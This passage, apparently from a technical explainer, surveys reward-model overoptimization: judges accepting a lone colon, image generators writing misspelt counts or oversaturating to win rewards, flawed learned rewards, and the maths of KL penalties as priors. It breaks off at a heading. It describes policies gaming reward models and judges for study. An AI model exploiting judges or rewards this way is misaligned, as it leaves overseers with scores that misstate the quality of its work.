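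However, part of the contrast comes from how the experiments were designed. The one-word search scored every token, and sensible words scored highest in all ten of the original models. In the gibberish study, the scrambling steered the policy into nonsense from the start, so the study hardly tested readable answers. It shows that nonsense can outscore good answers, but not that the highest-scoring text is nonsense. When Christian and colleagues let their search use any token, it produced half-readable strings about love. A cleaner comparison would run one strong search on one reward model at several lengths, allowing both readable and unreadable text.

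A reward model can also peak on short texts that answer nothing. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that are given a question and a reference answer and judge whether a response is correct. Many of these judges often accepted a lone colon, a blank space or an opening phrase with no answer after it. On one set of questions, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters accepted a blank space 77% of the time, GPT-4o 9% of the time and Claude 4 never. The researchers first noticed the problem when a training run collapsed because the policy had learned to earn reward with the opening phrase alone.

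## Which images and behaviours do reward models score highest?

Training an image generator against a reward model usually produces still-recognizable images with exaggerated styles and malformed objects. Colours become too vivid, limbs appear twice, and a prompt for a drawing can yield a photograph. Reward models for behaviour can have stranger peaks. One gave full reward when the goal the agent was supposed to reach had disappeared.

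### How an image gets a score

Many image reward models start from a network such as CLIP, which turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, or embeddings, that are close together when the text fits the image. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used one such model, the LAION aesthetic predictor, as a reward. The predictor multiplies each number in an image's embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its developers fitted the weights to 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, and the highest-rated images were mostly artworks. This sum has no peak of its own, because it keeps rising as the embedding moves in one direction. The highest-scoring image is the one whose embedding lies furthest in that direction, whether or not it resembles anything people rated.

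PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between two images for the same prompt. Newer reward models use larger networks and more data. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Bradley–Terry formula on about 5 million votes from Arena, a platform where people compare images from competing generators.

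These models differ widely in accuracy. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on two sets of human preferences. Plain CLIP matched people's choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. HPS reached 73%, and two newer models reached about 88%.

### Sending the gradient into the generator

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of, say, 50 steps. Every step is differentiable, and so are most image reward models. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, could therefore follow the reward's gradient back through the image and into the generator's weights θ:

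θ ← θ + ε ∂r(G_θ(x_T, c), c)/∂θ

Here x_T is the starting noise, c is the prompt, G_θ is the whole denoising process and r is the reward. The method is called DRaFT. It worked best when it followed the gradient through only the last denoising step, because gradients through many steps became extremely large.

DRaFT changes the generator's weights so that any starting noise leads to a higher-scoring image. DGN-AM sends a gradient along a similar path, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the code that the generator takes as input. DOODL, which Clark and colleagues use for comparison, also keeps the weights fixed and changes the starting noise, so it is activation maximization with a generator prior, applied to a reward model.

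Black and colleagues' method, DDPO, generates images, scores them, and makes the denoising steps that led to high scores more probable, without using the reward's gradient. This is closer to how developers train language models, but DRaFT maximized the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster.

A generator trained on natural images restricts the search as long as its weights stay fixed, but that restriction can disappear if the optimizer can change them. Black and colleagues showed this by training a generator with a reward for images that make large JPEG files. The generator first added sharp edges and fine noise, and eventually produced only noise. The reward measured file size correctly, since noise does make large JPEG files.

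### Eight turtles and a single style

When Black and colleagues trained an image generator against the aesthetic predictor, its natural-looking pictures of animals turned into artistic drawings, as might be expected from ratings that favoured artworks. A reward for matching the prompt failed less predictably. LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, described each image, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". The misspelt label influenced LLaVA's description, so the generator could get a high reward without drawing the right number of turtles.

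Clark and colleagues' images also improved at first under the aesthetic predictor, but then converged on a few very similar high-scoring pictures. The researchers took this collapse as a sign of a deficient reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that the collapse comes from maximizing the average score, whatever the reward. If one picture of a fox scores 8.0 and a thousand others score 7.9, a generator gets the highest possible average by always drawing the first picture, even if every score is accurate.

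Both explanations are partly true. People want variety, and a reward that scores one image at a time can't measure it. But collapse alone doesn't show that the reward model scored any particular image wrongly. The style of the surviving images is more informative. Clark and colleagues got more colourful and less photorealistic images when they used HPS as the reward. A generator trained on three rewards together added rich detail even when the prompt called for a simple style.

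### A bias for every reward

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewards on the same generator, an open model called Janus-Pro. They trained it separately against three rewards and against one combination:

- HPS, which predicts human preferences
- Grounding DINO, which detects whether the requested objects are present
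- ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether the image fits the prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training on HPS produced images with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. It raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for containing the right objects. Training on Grounding DINO and ORM produced simple scenes with a centred object, which are easy to check against a prompt, but the aesthetic and preference scores fell. Training on the combination was more stable, though the images were still oversaturated.

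Ba and colleagues saw a similar conflict when they trained a generator against plain CLIP. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while two human-preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. They attribute such failures partly to weak reward models and partly to differences between prompts. The best possible image for one prompt may score much lower than the best for another, so if both are pushed toward the same target score, the lower-scoring one can gain the extra points only from the reward model's errors. But the shared target is a constant in their formula, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The more basic problem is that nothing stops the search when it reaches the best image for a prompt.

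The generator drew malformed objects and bodies under all four of Hong and colleagues' rewards, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one image, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards didn't prevent this, the researchers scored 202 pairs of images, each with one intact and one flawed image for the same prompt. The table includes ImageReward (another preference model), the aesthetic predictor and ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues developed to detect such flaws.

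| Reward | Intact image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS preferred the unflawed image little more often than chance, and the aesthetic predictor gave the flawed image the higher score in 58% of pairs. Grounding DINO usually gave both images the same score, but when its scores differed, it was right 78% of the time. It can still detect a racket with a bent frame, so training against it does little to make the generator straighten the frame. ArtifactReward's score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. It had an advantage on this test because its developers had tuned the question on labelled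 images to separate flawed images from unflawed ones.

Flawed rewards can still improve a generator. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the realism of images on a separate benchmark. All four reward settings raised the rating of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro model. HPS, for example, raised it from 0.36 to 0.45. The 7-billion-parameter version started at 0.55. HPS lowered its rating to 0.47 and Grounding DINO lowered it to 0.52, while the other two settings raised it slightly. A better generator may improve less with a rough reward and get worse if it exploits the reward's flaws, though two model sizes are too few to establish this.

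### What 5 million votes left out

Ban and colleagues used much stronger generators and a reward model trained on far more votes. They still found that training FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, on the preference reward alone kept raising the reward while image quality levelled off and then declined. The best checkpoint was about level with the original generator. Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as judge, chose its images 51% of the time, and GPT-5.4 chose them 42% of the time. The same kind of training harmed Ideogram 4, which ranks higher than FLUX.2-dev on Arena's leaderboard. The two judges chose the trained version's images only 27% and 29% of the time.

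They then added two checklists. The first checks whether the image contains what the prompt requested, using an average of 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt. The second checks for things the prompt did not call for, and applies only to prompts that leave little room for invention. Both are needed because adding unrequested things can raise an image's score on the first checklist. For example, one prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on the preference reward and the first checklist added a solid wooden horse on the table, which made the toys easier to recognize.

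With both checklists, Gemini preferred the trained FLUX.2-dev to the original 64% of the time. Ban and colleagues then examined 205 of the trained model's failures and found two recurring faults that neither the votes nor the checklists had prevented. The model added garbled writing to scenes when nobody had requested text, such as strings of nonsense letters on a napkin. It also drifted toward photorealism. When a prompt specified the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish illustrator of children's books, the original model kept to that style, but the trained one produced something closer to a photograph.

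This drift toward photographs is the opposite of what Black and colleagues saw, where photographs became drawings. The direction therefore depends on the reward model and isn't a general effect of optimizing a generator. Ban and colleagues had to write separate detectors for garbled text and photographic drift, which cancel any positive preference reward when they find a fault. The detectors alone did not raise the overall win rate, but the resulting generator failed on different prompts from the earlier version, and averaging the two generators' weights gave the best result. In blind votes on Arena, the combined generator scored 69 rating points above the original, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

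With the checklists in place, training the reward model on more votes raised the win rate, from 54% with about 10,000 votes to 61% with 100,000 and 64% with the full set. But each vote compares two images as a whole. A voter who prefers an image for its lighting also votes for the nonsense on the napkin, and the reward model can't separate the two unless other votes distinguish them.

### Searching for behaviour to repair a reward model

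A search for high-scoring behaviour works on a trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, used such searches to find a reward model's errors before an agent could exploit them. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a generative model of the environment, which estimates how probable each trajectory τ is. It then searches for the trajectory that maximizes

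J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The first term, J, measures how useful it is to show the trajectory to a person. The second, weighted by λ, favours trajectories the environment could plausibly produce. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward model learns from the labels, and the search begins again. Reddy and colleagues cite *Feature Visualization* as one inspiration. When J is the predicted reward, the method is the same as activation maximization with an image prior, except that it optimizes a trajectory instead of an image and the result becomes training data.

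ReQueST uses four versions of J. The last column gives typical results from a racing game in which the reward model sees the track from above.

| J maximizes | Purpose | Result in the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | Find behaviour that scores too high | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Negative predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
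| Disagreement among four copies of the reward model | Find cases the model can't yet judge | The car drives to the road's edge and slows down |
| Difference from earlier examples | Make the training data more varied | The car stands still |

In a navigation task, a user's labels corrected a reward model that at first peaked in the wrong place. The agent had to reach a goal area near the lower left of a map and avoid a trap near the upper right. In training it started in the lower left corner, so it almost never came near the trap. The reward model's first examples were neutral positions near the start and good ones further up and to the right, inside the goal. The model extrapolated that further up and to the right was better, so the first reward-maximizing queries landed in the upper right corner, far beyond the goal. After the user labelled these positions neutral, the queries began to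 gather inside the goal.

Reddy and colleagues then tested agents that started in the upper right corner, with the trap in their way. The agent trained with ReQueST never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models had learned only from behaviour in the training environment never reached the goal, and 75% of their attempts ended in failure. The researchers designed the task to produce this contrast, since the other methods' training data was very unlikely to include the trap. ReQueST also outperformed the alternatives in the racing game, where training and test conditions were the same.

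The reward-maximizing queries were not responsible for most of this success. In the navigation task, removing them did not reduce the reward model's accuracy, but removing the queries about disagreement reduced it. In the racing game, the queries for low reward mattered most, because unsafe driving was rare in the other data. Searching for a reward model's peaks can expose an error, but other kinds of query may correct the same error.

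The best realism weight depended on the task. For navigation it was zero, since any point on a map is easy to label and the useful points were ones the agent rarely visited. For recognizing handwritten digits, an intermediate weight worked best. In the racing game, even a high weight gave incomprehensible trajectories, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each trajectory from a real situation and allow only the next steps their model of the game could produce. Image researchers similarly replaced penalties on pixels with a generator.

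The users in all these experiments were computer programs that labelled behaviour with the true reward. The results therefore show that the queries are informative, but not that people could understand them, and making them understandable was a main reason for the realism term.

### A reward for a missing goal

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, looked for errors by computing the gradient of the reward with respect to each input pixel. Activation maximization uses the same gradient to search for high-scoring inputs, but they used it only to see which pixels mattered. They then tested their guesses on inputs they made by hand.

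In the simplest environment Michaud and colleagues studied, an agent moves around a small grid and earns a reward of 1 when it covers a goal block. The learned reward closely matched the true one in ordinary play, but it followed a different rule. It was about 0 if any goal block was visible and about 1 if none was. The two rules agree when there is exactly one goal, because the agent hides the block by standing on it. With no goal on the grid, the learned reward was close to 1. With two goals, one of them covered by the agent, it was close to 0, and with many goals it was strongly negative.

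An agent that could destroy goal blocks would therefore earn this reward without reaching any of them. Giving realism a heavy weight in the search keeps queries understandable, but the search would then probably miss this error, because a grid with no goal never occurs in the environment.

Another shortcut appeared in the Atari game Seaquest, where the learned reward depended mainly on the score display. Seaquest updates this display as soon as the player earns a point. Breakout updates its display one step later, too late to help the reward model, and the learned reward there depended on the ball instead.

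A wrong rule doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. Agents trained on the faulty grid reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a grid with two goals. The faulty reward there was about 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. These reward models also had the advantage of learning from exact rewards instead of human judgments. Their errors came from gaps in the training examples, which showed only an expert playing under normal conditions.

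### Why the images don't look like static

Clark and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the early work on fooling images. They used the "cat" score of ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, as the reward for a diffusion model prompted to draw a bear, a dog or a mouse. The model produced animals that kept their own shapes but had cat-like textures, whereas a pixel search on such a classifier usually ends in noise. The classifier relies heavily on texture, and the diffusion model could change the texture while still drawing an animal.

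The same division appears with reward models. The generator supplies recognizable objects and scenes, so the remaining errors are ones it can produce, such as saturated colour, an unrequested style, an extra limb or a written number. Image reward models may still have noisy peaks, because none of these studies searched the pixels directly. The generator's constraint on the images can also weaken as optimization continues. Hong and colleagues' HPS run began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps, and optimizing the reward for large files eventually produced static.

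Errors of style and structure are also harder to catch than noise. An image of pure noise is obviously not a starfish, but an oversaturated landscape or a photographic version of a storybook scene may look like a success until someone compares it with the prompt.

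## Is the KL penalty the same thing as an image prior?

Mathematically, the KL penalty and an image prior are nearly the same. Both multiply an output's probability under a model of ordinary outputs by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's score. Activation maximization looks for the output with the highest product, while RLHF aims to produce each output with probability proportional to that product. Both methods will favor a bad output with a high score unless the prior makes it improbable enough to offset that score.

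### A dispute about faces

The comparison came up in an argument about image generators. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) disputed the idea that a machine trained to learn human values would probably miss some vital part of them. Grace argued that generators trained on faces don't leave out noses, even though a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. A critic answered that a network may well learn what a face is, but the most face-like image it could find would not look human.

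One commenter on the essay defended the analogy, arguing that modern image generators sample from a learned distribution of images, with a second network steering the sampling toward what the user asked for, rather than maximizing a face score. DeepDream maximized only the score from a network like the second one, and it produced poor images. By the same reasoning, you get a good essay by sampling from the essays people might write, conditional on the essay being good.

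Another commenter agreed that this combination gives good faces but explained it differently. In their account, the steering pushes the face score up and the generative model limits that push, as a KL penalty does in RLHF. This trades quality for typicality, but little quality is lost for faces because they are typical of the images the generator learned from. The commenter predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get by using a face classifier to guide a diffusion model trained on all images except those containing faces.

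The two sides disagreed less about the mechanism than about its drawbacks. The commenter who defended the analogy also noted that, in planning systems built on diffusion models, giving the second network more weight produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

### Activation maximization as sampling

The argument becomes precise once activation maximization is written in terms of probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues take this reading from Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGN), the successor to DGN-AM that added noise at each step. It starts from the joint probability of an image x and a class c:

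p(x, c) = p(x) p(c|x)

Here p(x) is the probability of seeing the image at all, and p(c|x) is the classifier's probability for the class. An image of static can have a high p(c|x), but its p(x) is tiny. To draw images in proportion to the product, one repeats the step

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(c|x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise

The ε₁ term moves the image toward the class, the ε₂ term moves it toward realistic images in general, and the noise keeps the search from settling on one picture. PPGN applies this step to a generator's codes instead of pixels.

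Earlier methods then differ mainly in the prior they assume:

| Method | Prior | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | Every image equally probable | No |
| Pixel-norm penalty | Bell curve around the average image | No |
| DGN-AM | Bell curve over the generator's codes | No |
| PPGN | Learned distribution over the codes | Yes |

Nguyen and colleagues also count blurring and jitter as simple versions of p(x). Jitter fits that description less well, because it makes the search increase the average activation over many shifted copies of the image, which changes the score more than the prior.

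The two step sizes set the balance between score and prior. If the steps are small and the noise has a variance of 2ε₂, the images settle into a distribution proportional to

p(x) p(c|x)^(ε₁/ε₂)

Without noise, the search climbs to a peak of this same distribution instead of sampling from it.

Guided diffusion models use the same balance. Classifier guidance adds the gradient of log p(c|x), multiplied by a guidance scale s, to the direction in which the diffusion model removes noise (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model*). With s = 1 this follows Bayes' rule, and a larger s gives the classifier more weight. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) describes the effect as trading variety for the quality of individual images, similar to sampling at a low temperature.

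### The same formula in RLHF

For a single prompt, RLHF maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty:

E[r(y)] − β E[log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Both averages are over the policy's own responses y. Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, which turns the objective into

−β E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)))]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, but its values don't add up to 1. Let Z be their sum over all responses, and define

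π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is π\*.

This is the formula from the previous section in different notation. If the reward is log p(c|x), the reference policy is p(x), and β is ε₂/ε₁, then π\* is exactly the distribution that the noisy image search samples from.

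*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and colleagues, 2022) interprets π\* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and e^(r/β) acting as the likelihood. Training is then variational inference, which means adjusting a manageable distribution until it is as close as possible to a posterior that nobody can compute directly. Korbak's later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), adds that the KL penalty follows from the inference problem rather than being an extra term in the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory instead of a single response.

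*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that when β makes the penalty strong, the update is modest, and when β makes it very weak, the reward counts as nearly absolute truth. It also cautions that explicit penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. The formula describes the policy at the optimum, and many training runs stop before reaching it.

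The Bayesian reading does not make the reward more accurate, because Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood in the same way whether or not the likelihood is correct. In ordinary inference, a likelihood is the probability of something observed. Here the "observation" is an assumption that the response is optimal, and the developer's choice of β sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence for it.

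Another difference is that a classifier's log p(c|x) can't exceed zero, because a probability can't exceed 1, while a reward model's score has no upper limit. Suppose a classifier gives a fooling image of static 99.99% confidence and a real photograph 88%. With β = 1, the fooling image's higher score multiplies its probability by only 1.14 relative to the photograph's, so even a weak prior against static would outweigh it. With a reward model, an output's lead in score can be large enough to outweigh any prior that gives the output a nonzero probability. The raw class scores that many image researchers maximize also have no upper limit, which may be one reason those researchers need stronger priors.

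### Where the match breaks down

The KL divergence is a difference between two averages:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y)] − E[log π_ref(y)]

If RLHF kept only the π_ref term of the KL penalty, its best policy would always give the one response with the highest r(y) + β log π_ref(y). That is activation maximization with the penalty R(x) = −β log p(x). RLHF's actual optimum differs from this only because the KL penalty also includes E[log π(y)]. This term is lower when the policy spreads its probability over many responses, so penalizing it rewards variety.

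The most probable outcome of a distribution can be quite unlike its typical outcomes. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although nearly every real sequence has roughly 60 heads. Similarly, a language model's most probable text tends to be very short or one word repeated, unlike the text it normally produces. A search for the peak of a good prior can therefore return something strange even when samples from that prior look fine.

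An image prior also penalizes each image separately, while the KL penalty is an average over responses. If one response in a thousand has a log-probability under the reference policy that is 2,048 nats lower than an ordinary answer's, it adds only about 2 nats to the average. A small divergence therefore doesn't rule out a few very strange responses, which matters if a reward model's largest errors are rare but enormous.

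Pixel-norm and total-variation penalties are cruder priors than a reference policy because they contain no information about what objects look like. A reference policy assigns a probability to every word given all the words before it, so it can assign lower probability to a story that contradicts itself or an answer that ignores the question. Its closer counterpart in image research is a generator trained on photographs.

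Even there, DGN-AM differs from a KL penalty because it can return only images that its generator can produce. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a language model normally gives every finite sequence of tokens some probability above zero. A KL penalty can therefore discourage a string but can't rule it out.

### Five possible answers

Wahi also gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A prompt has five possible answers, and the reward model overrates the two rarest.

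| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

We find the best policy for a given β by multiplying each reference probability by e^(proxy reward/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For 1/β = 6, answer C gets 0.16 × e^4.8 ≈ 19.4 and answer D gets 0.035 × e^5.52 ≈ 8.7. The five products add up to about 35.2, so C's share is 55% and D's is 25%.

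| 1/β | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.30 | 0.31 | A (50%) |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.51 | C (35%) |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.67 | C (55%) |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.40 | D (47%) |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | E (100%) |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward peaks near 1/β = 6 and then falls. This is overoptimization without training noise or any failure to find the optimum. At first, weakening the penalty mostly moves probability from the worthless answer A to the good answer C. Later it moves probability from C to D and E.

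He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give a formula that shows when one answer overtakes another. Under the best policy, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities is

π\*(1) / π\*(2) = (π_ref(1) / π_ref(2)) × e^((r(1) − r(2))/β)

Answer C starts out 32 times as probable as E, but E's proxy reward is 0.2 higher. E becomes more probable than C when the reward gap divided by β exceeds ln 32, or about 3.5 nats, which happens once 1/β passes about 17.

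The example also shows how searching for the peak differs from sampling. When 1/β is between about 1.8 and 12.7, C is the most probable answer, so a search for the single best output gets a true reward of 0.9. Sampling from the same distribution averages 0.67 at best, because it still produces the other answers. With these numbers, activation maximization does better than RLHF over a wide range of settings.

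Whether the KL penalty helps depends on where the reward model's errors lie. Wahi tried another proxy, with rewards of 0.90, 0.50, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.10 for answers A to E, so that the only serious error is on the most common answer. The true reward now falls as soon as optimization begins, dropping from 0.31 to about 0.19 at 1/β = 6 and to zero in the limit. No penalty strength makes this optimization worthwhile, because the prior also gives the overrated answer a high probability. The KL penalty protects against errors on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces, but not against errors on common ones.

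Wahi shows that if the reward model's errors all lie within an interval of width M, moving a policy d nats away from the reference changes its average error by at most M√(d/2). This guarantee is general but weak. At 1/β = 6, the policy in the first example is 1.15 nats from the reference and M is 1, so the bound is 0.76, but the actual change is 0.13. Since the average error can't change by more than M anyway, the bound adds no information beyond 2 nats, and Gao and colleagues' best-of-N experiments went to about 10 nats.

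### What gibberish costs

Real responses are long, so the prior can penalise gibberish much more than in the five-answer example. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish scored an average of 26.3 points above GPT-5. Suppose a 2,048-token string has the same lead over a good answer. By He and colleagues' formula, the best policy favours the good answer only if its log-probability under the reference policy is more than 26.3/β nats higher than the string's.

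Zhang and colleagues didn't use a KL penalty, so the costs in this table are assumptions.

| Assumed extra cost per token | Total extra cost | Penalty excludes the gibberish if β exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 20,480 nats | 0.0013 |
| 1 nat | 2,048 nats | 0.013 |
| 0.1 nats | 205 nats | 0.13 |

An extra 10 nats per token is realistic for randomly chosen tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a language model's loss on them must average at least 11.8 nats per token, and its loss on ordinary text is far lower. Almost any KL penalty a developer might use would then be enough to keep the gibberish from outscoring ordinary text. At Ziegler and colleagues' β of 0.1, the gibberish would score higher only if the difference in loss were less than about 0.13 nats per token.

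Zhang and colleagues' gibberish was repetitive, however, and a language model finds repetition predictable. After "Concat" has appeared fifty times, another "Concat" has little surprisal. Suppose the first 100 tokens each have 10 nats more surprisal than ordinary prose, and the remaining 1,948 each have 0.1 nats more. The total excess is about 1,195 nats, and the threshold for β rises from 0.0013 to 0.022. If the repeated part were more predictable than ordinary prose, its excess would be negative, and a longer string could have a lower total than a shorter one. The reference policy can thus have strange peaks, as Shabalin and colleagues' fluency penalty did.

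The number of bad strings also matters. The formula for two outputs also holds for two groups of outputs if every output in a group has the same score, with the group's total probability replacing that of a single output. If a million variants of the gibberish are equally probable and score equally well, the penalty for the whole group is about 14 nats smaller than for one variant alone. That difference is negligible compared with 20,480 nats but would matter if the total penalty were small.

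The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a penalty that worked for one reward model may be too weak for another whose scores are more spread out.

We can use these thresholds to work out which response the best policy would favour, but not which one training would find. Even if β were too low to exclude a string that adds 20,480 nats of KL divergence, an ordinary training run would probably miss it unless a series of gradually stranger responses, each scoring higher than the last, led to it.

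### What the prior has never seen

The KL penalty trades quality for typicality because it holds back a good answer that is rare under the reference policy as strongly as it would equally rare gibberish. Suppose the best answer in the first example, C, had a reference probability of 0.0016 instead of 0.16, with the difference going to the worthless answer A. The true reward would then peak at about 0.38 instead of 0.67, because D and E would already dominate by the time the penalty was weak enough for C to become likely.

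He and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small diffusion model trained on clusters of points. Several clusters had high rewards, including a central one that the reference model rarely produced. A large β kept the reward from rising, and a small β made the model collapse onto only a few clusters. Their method applies the penalty only to samples that the reward model ranks much higher than two other reward models do. They report that penalizing about 10% of samples was enough to prevent reward hacking in their image experiments. The method can't detect an error that all three reward models share.

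They also periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the trained one. This lets the generator move further, but it weakens the prior. If the penalty applied to every sample and each round reached its optimum, k rounds would multiply the original probabilities by e^(r/β) k times, the same as a single round with β divided by k.

The prediction about faces concerns an extreme case, a prior that has never seen the thing it is supposed to help produce. The closest test comes from Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*. They took a diffusion model trained on bedrooms and asked it to restore a photograph of a face with most of its pixels masked and noise on the rest. The model's weights stayed fixed. The search adjusted only the starting noise z to reduce the mismatch with the visible pixels:

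minimize ‖A(G(z)) − y‖²

Here G turns noise into an image, A hides the same pixels that are missing from the photograph, and y is what remains visible. The first images looked like a rough bedroom, with straight edges and boxy shapes. These features faded as the search continued, and it ended with an accurate face, close to what a model trained on faces produced.

So a generator can produce faces without having learned from any. But the visible pixels contributed far more information than a face classifier would. Jia and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the prior is a weighted mixture of M possible images. The probability of settling on the wrong one is at most

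C M e^(−δm)

where m is the number of measured values, δ is how much better the right image fits per measurement, and C limits how unequal the prior's weights are. Take a million possible images, C = 1,000 and δ = 0.001. With 196,608 measurements, the number of colour values in an image 256 pixels square, the bound is below 10⁻⁷⁶, and the choice of prior hardly matters. With a single measurement, the bound is far above 1 and guarantees nothing.

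A face score is a single number, so the prior would have to supply nearly everything else. Jia and colleagues found that weak priors fail when so much is left to them. When one large block of the image was missing, or the starting image was very small, mismatched models filled in structures that didn't fit. These results give some support to the prediction for a face classifier, but they also show that the bedroom model's range is much wider than its samples suggest.

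Other studies that come close to a test also change what guides the search. Nguyen and colleagues found that a generator trained on ImageNet could produce recognizable images for a classifier of scenes, so a generator prior can be useful beyond the classes it was trained for, although ImageNet's photographs already have plenty of scenery in the background. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to steer a diffusion model and got images closer to the classifier's training data than earlier methods had, including in styles such as cartoons and manga. But besides using the class score, their method matches the activation averages and variances stored in the classifier's layers during training, and it learns a new word for the prompt to represent each class.

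*Opt-In Art* (2024) added an artistic style missing from the prior more directly. It trained an image generator only on photographs, then trained a small add-on on a few works by one artist. In user studies and automatic evaluations, the results matched those of generators trained on huge numbers of paintings. Training on the examples changed the prior itself, which classifier guidance doesn't do. The counterpart for a language model is to train the reference policy on a few good answers of the missing kind before optimizing any reward. Those answers then incur a smaller KL penalty, so β can stay high enough to prevent gibberish.

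## Does staying close to a reference policy keep optimization where the reward model is right?

Staying close to a reference policy only partly keeps optimization where the reward model is right. A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference policy, regardless of which outputs the reward model has scored wrongly. The policy can still exploit errors on even very rare outputs if those errors are large enough. In several experiments the penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have, but in others it prevented failure in runs whose proxy reward was easy to exploit.

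### When does a harder search stop helping?

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β). Weakening the penalty slightly therefore gives more probability to every response that scores above the policy's current average and takes it from those that score below. If η stands for 1/β, each probability changes at the rate

dπ\*(y)/dη = π\*(y) (r(y) − E[r])

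Multiplying both sides by the true reward V(y) and adding up over all responses gives

dE[V]/dη = Cov(V, r)

The covariance is taken over outputs of the current policy π\*, not the reference policy. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) uses this identity to find the point where searching harder starts to lower the true reward. The true reward rises exactly as long as it is positively correlated with the proxy reward among the current policy's outputs.

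In Wahi's example with five possible answers, the true and proxy rewards have a correlation of 0.93 under the reference policy, so the reward model looks excellent. The correlation falls to about zero at 1/β = 6, where the true reward peaks. At 1/β = 20 it is −0.99, because the policy now gives nearly all its probability to answers C, D and E, which the proxy ranks in exactly the wrong order.

For small changes, Bakshi and Bose derive an approximate size for the gain in true reward:

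gain ≈ √2 ρ σ √KL

Here ρ is the correlation between true and proxy rewards under the reference policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. At 1/β = 2 in Wahi's example, the formula gives a predicted gain of 0.21, and the actual gain is 0.20. The formula describes only the start of the path, so a developer who measures ρ on the reference policy's outputs can predict the first improvements but not where they end.

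### Rare but enormous errors

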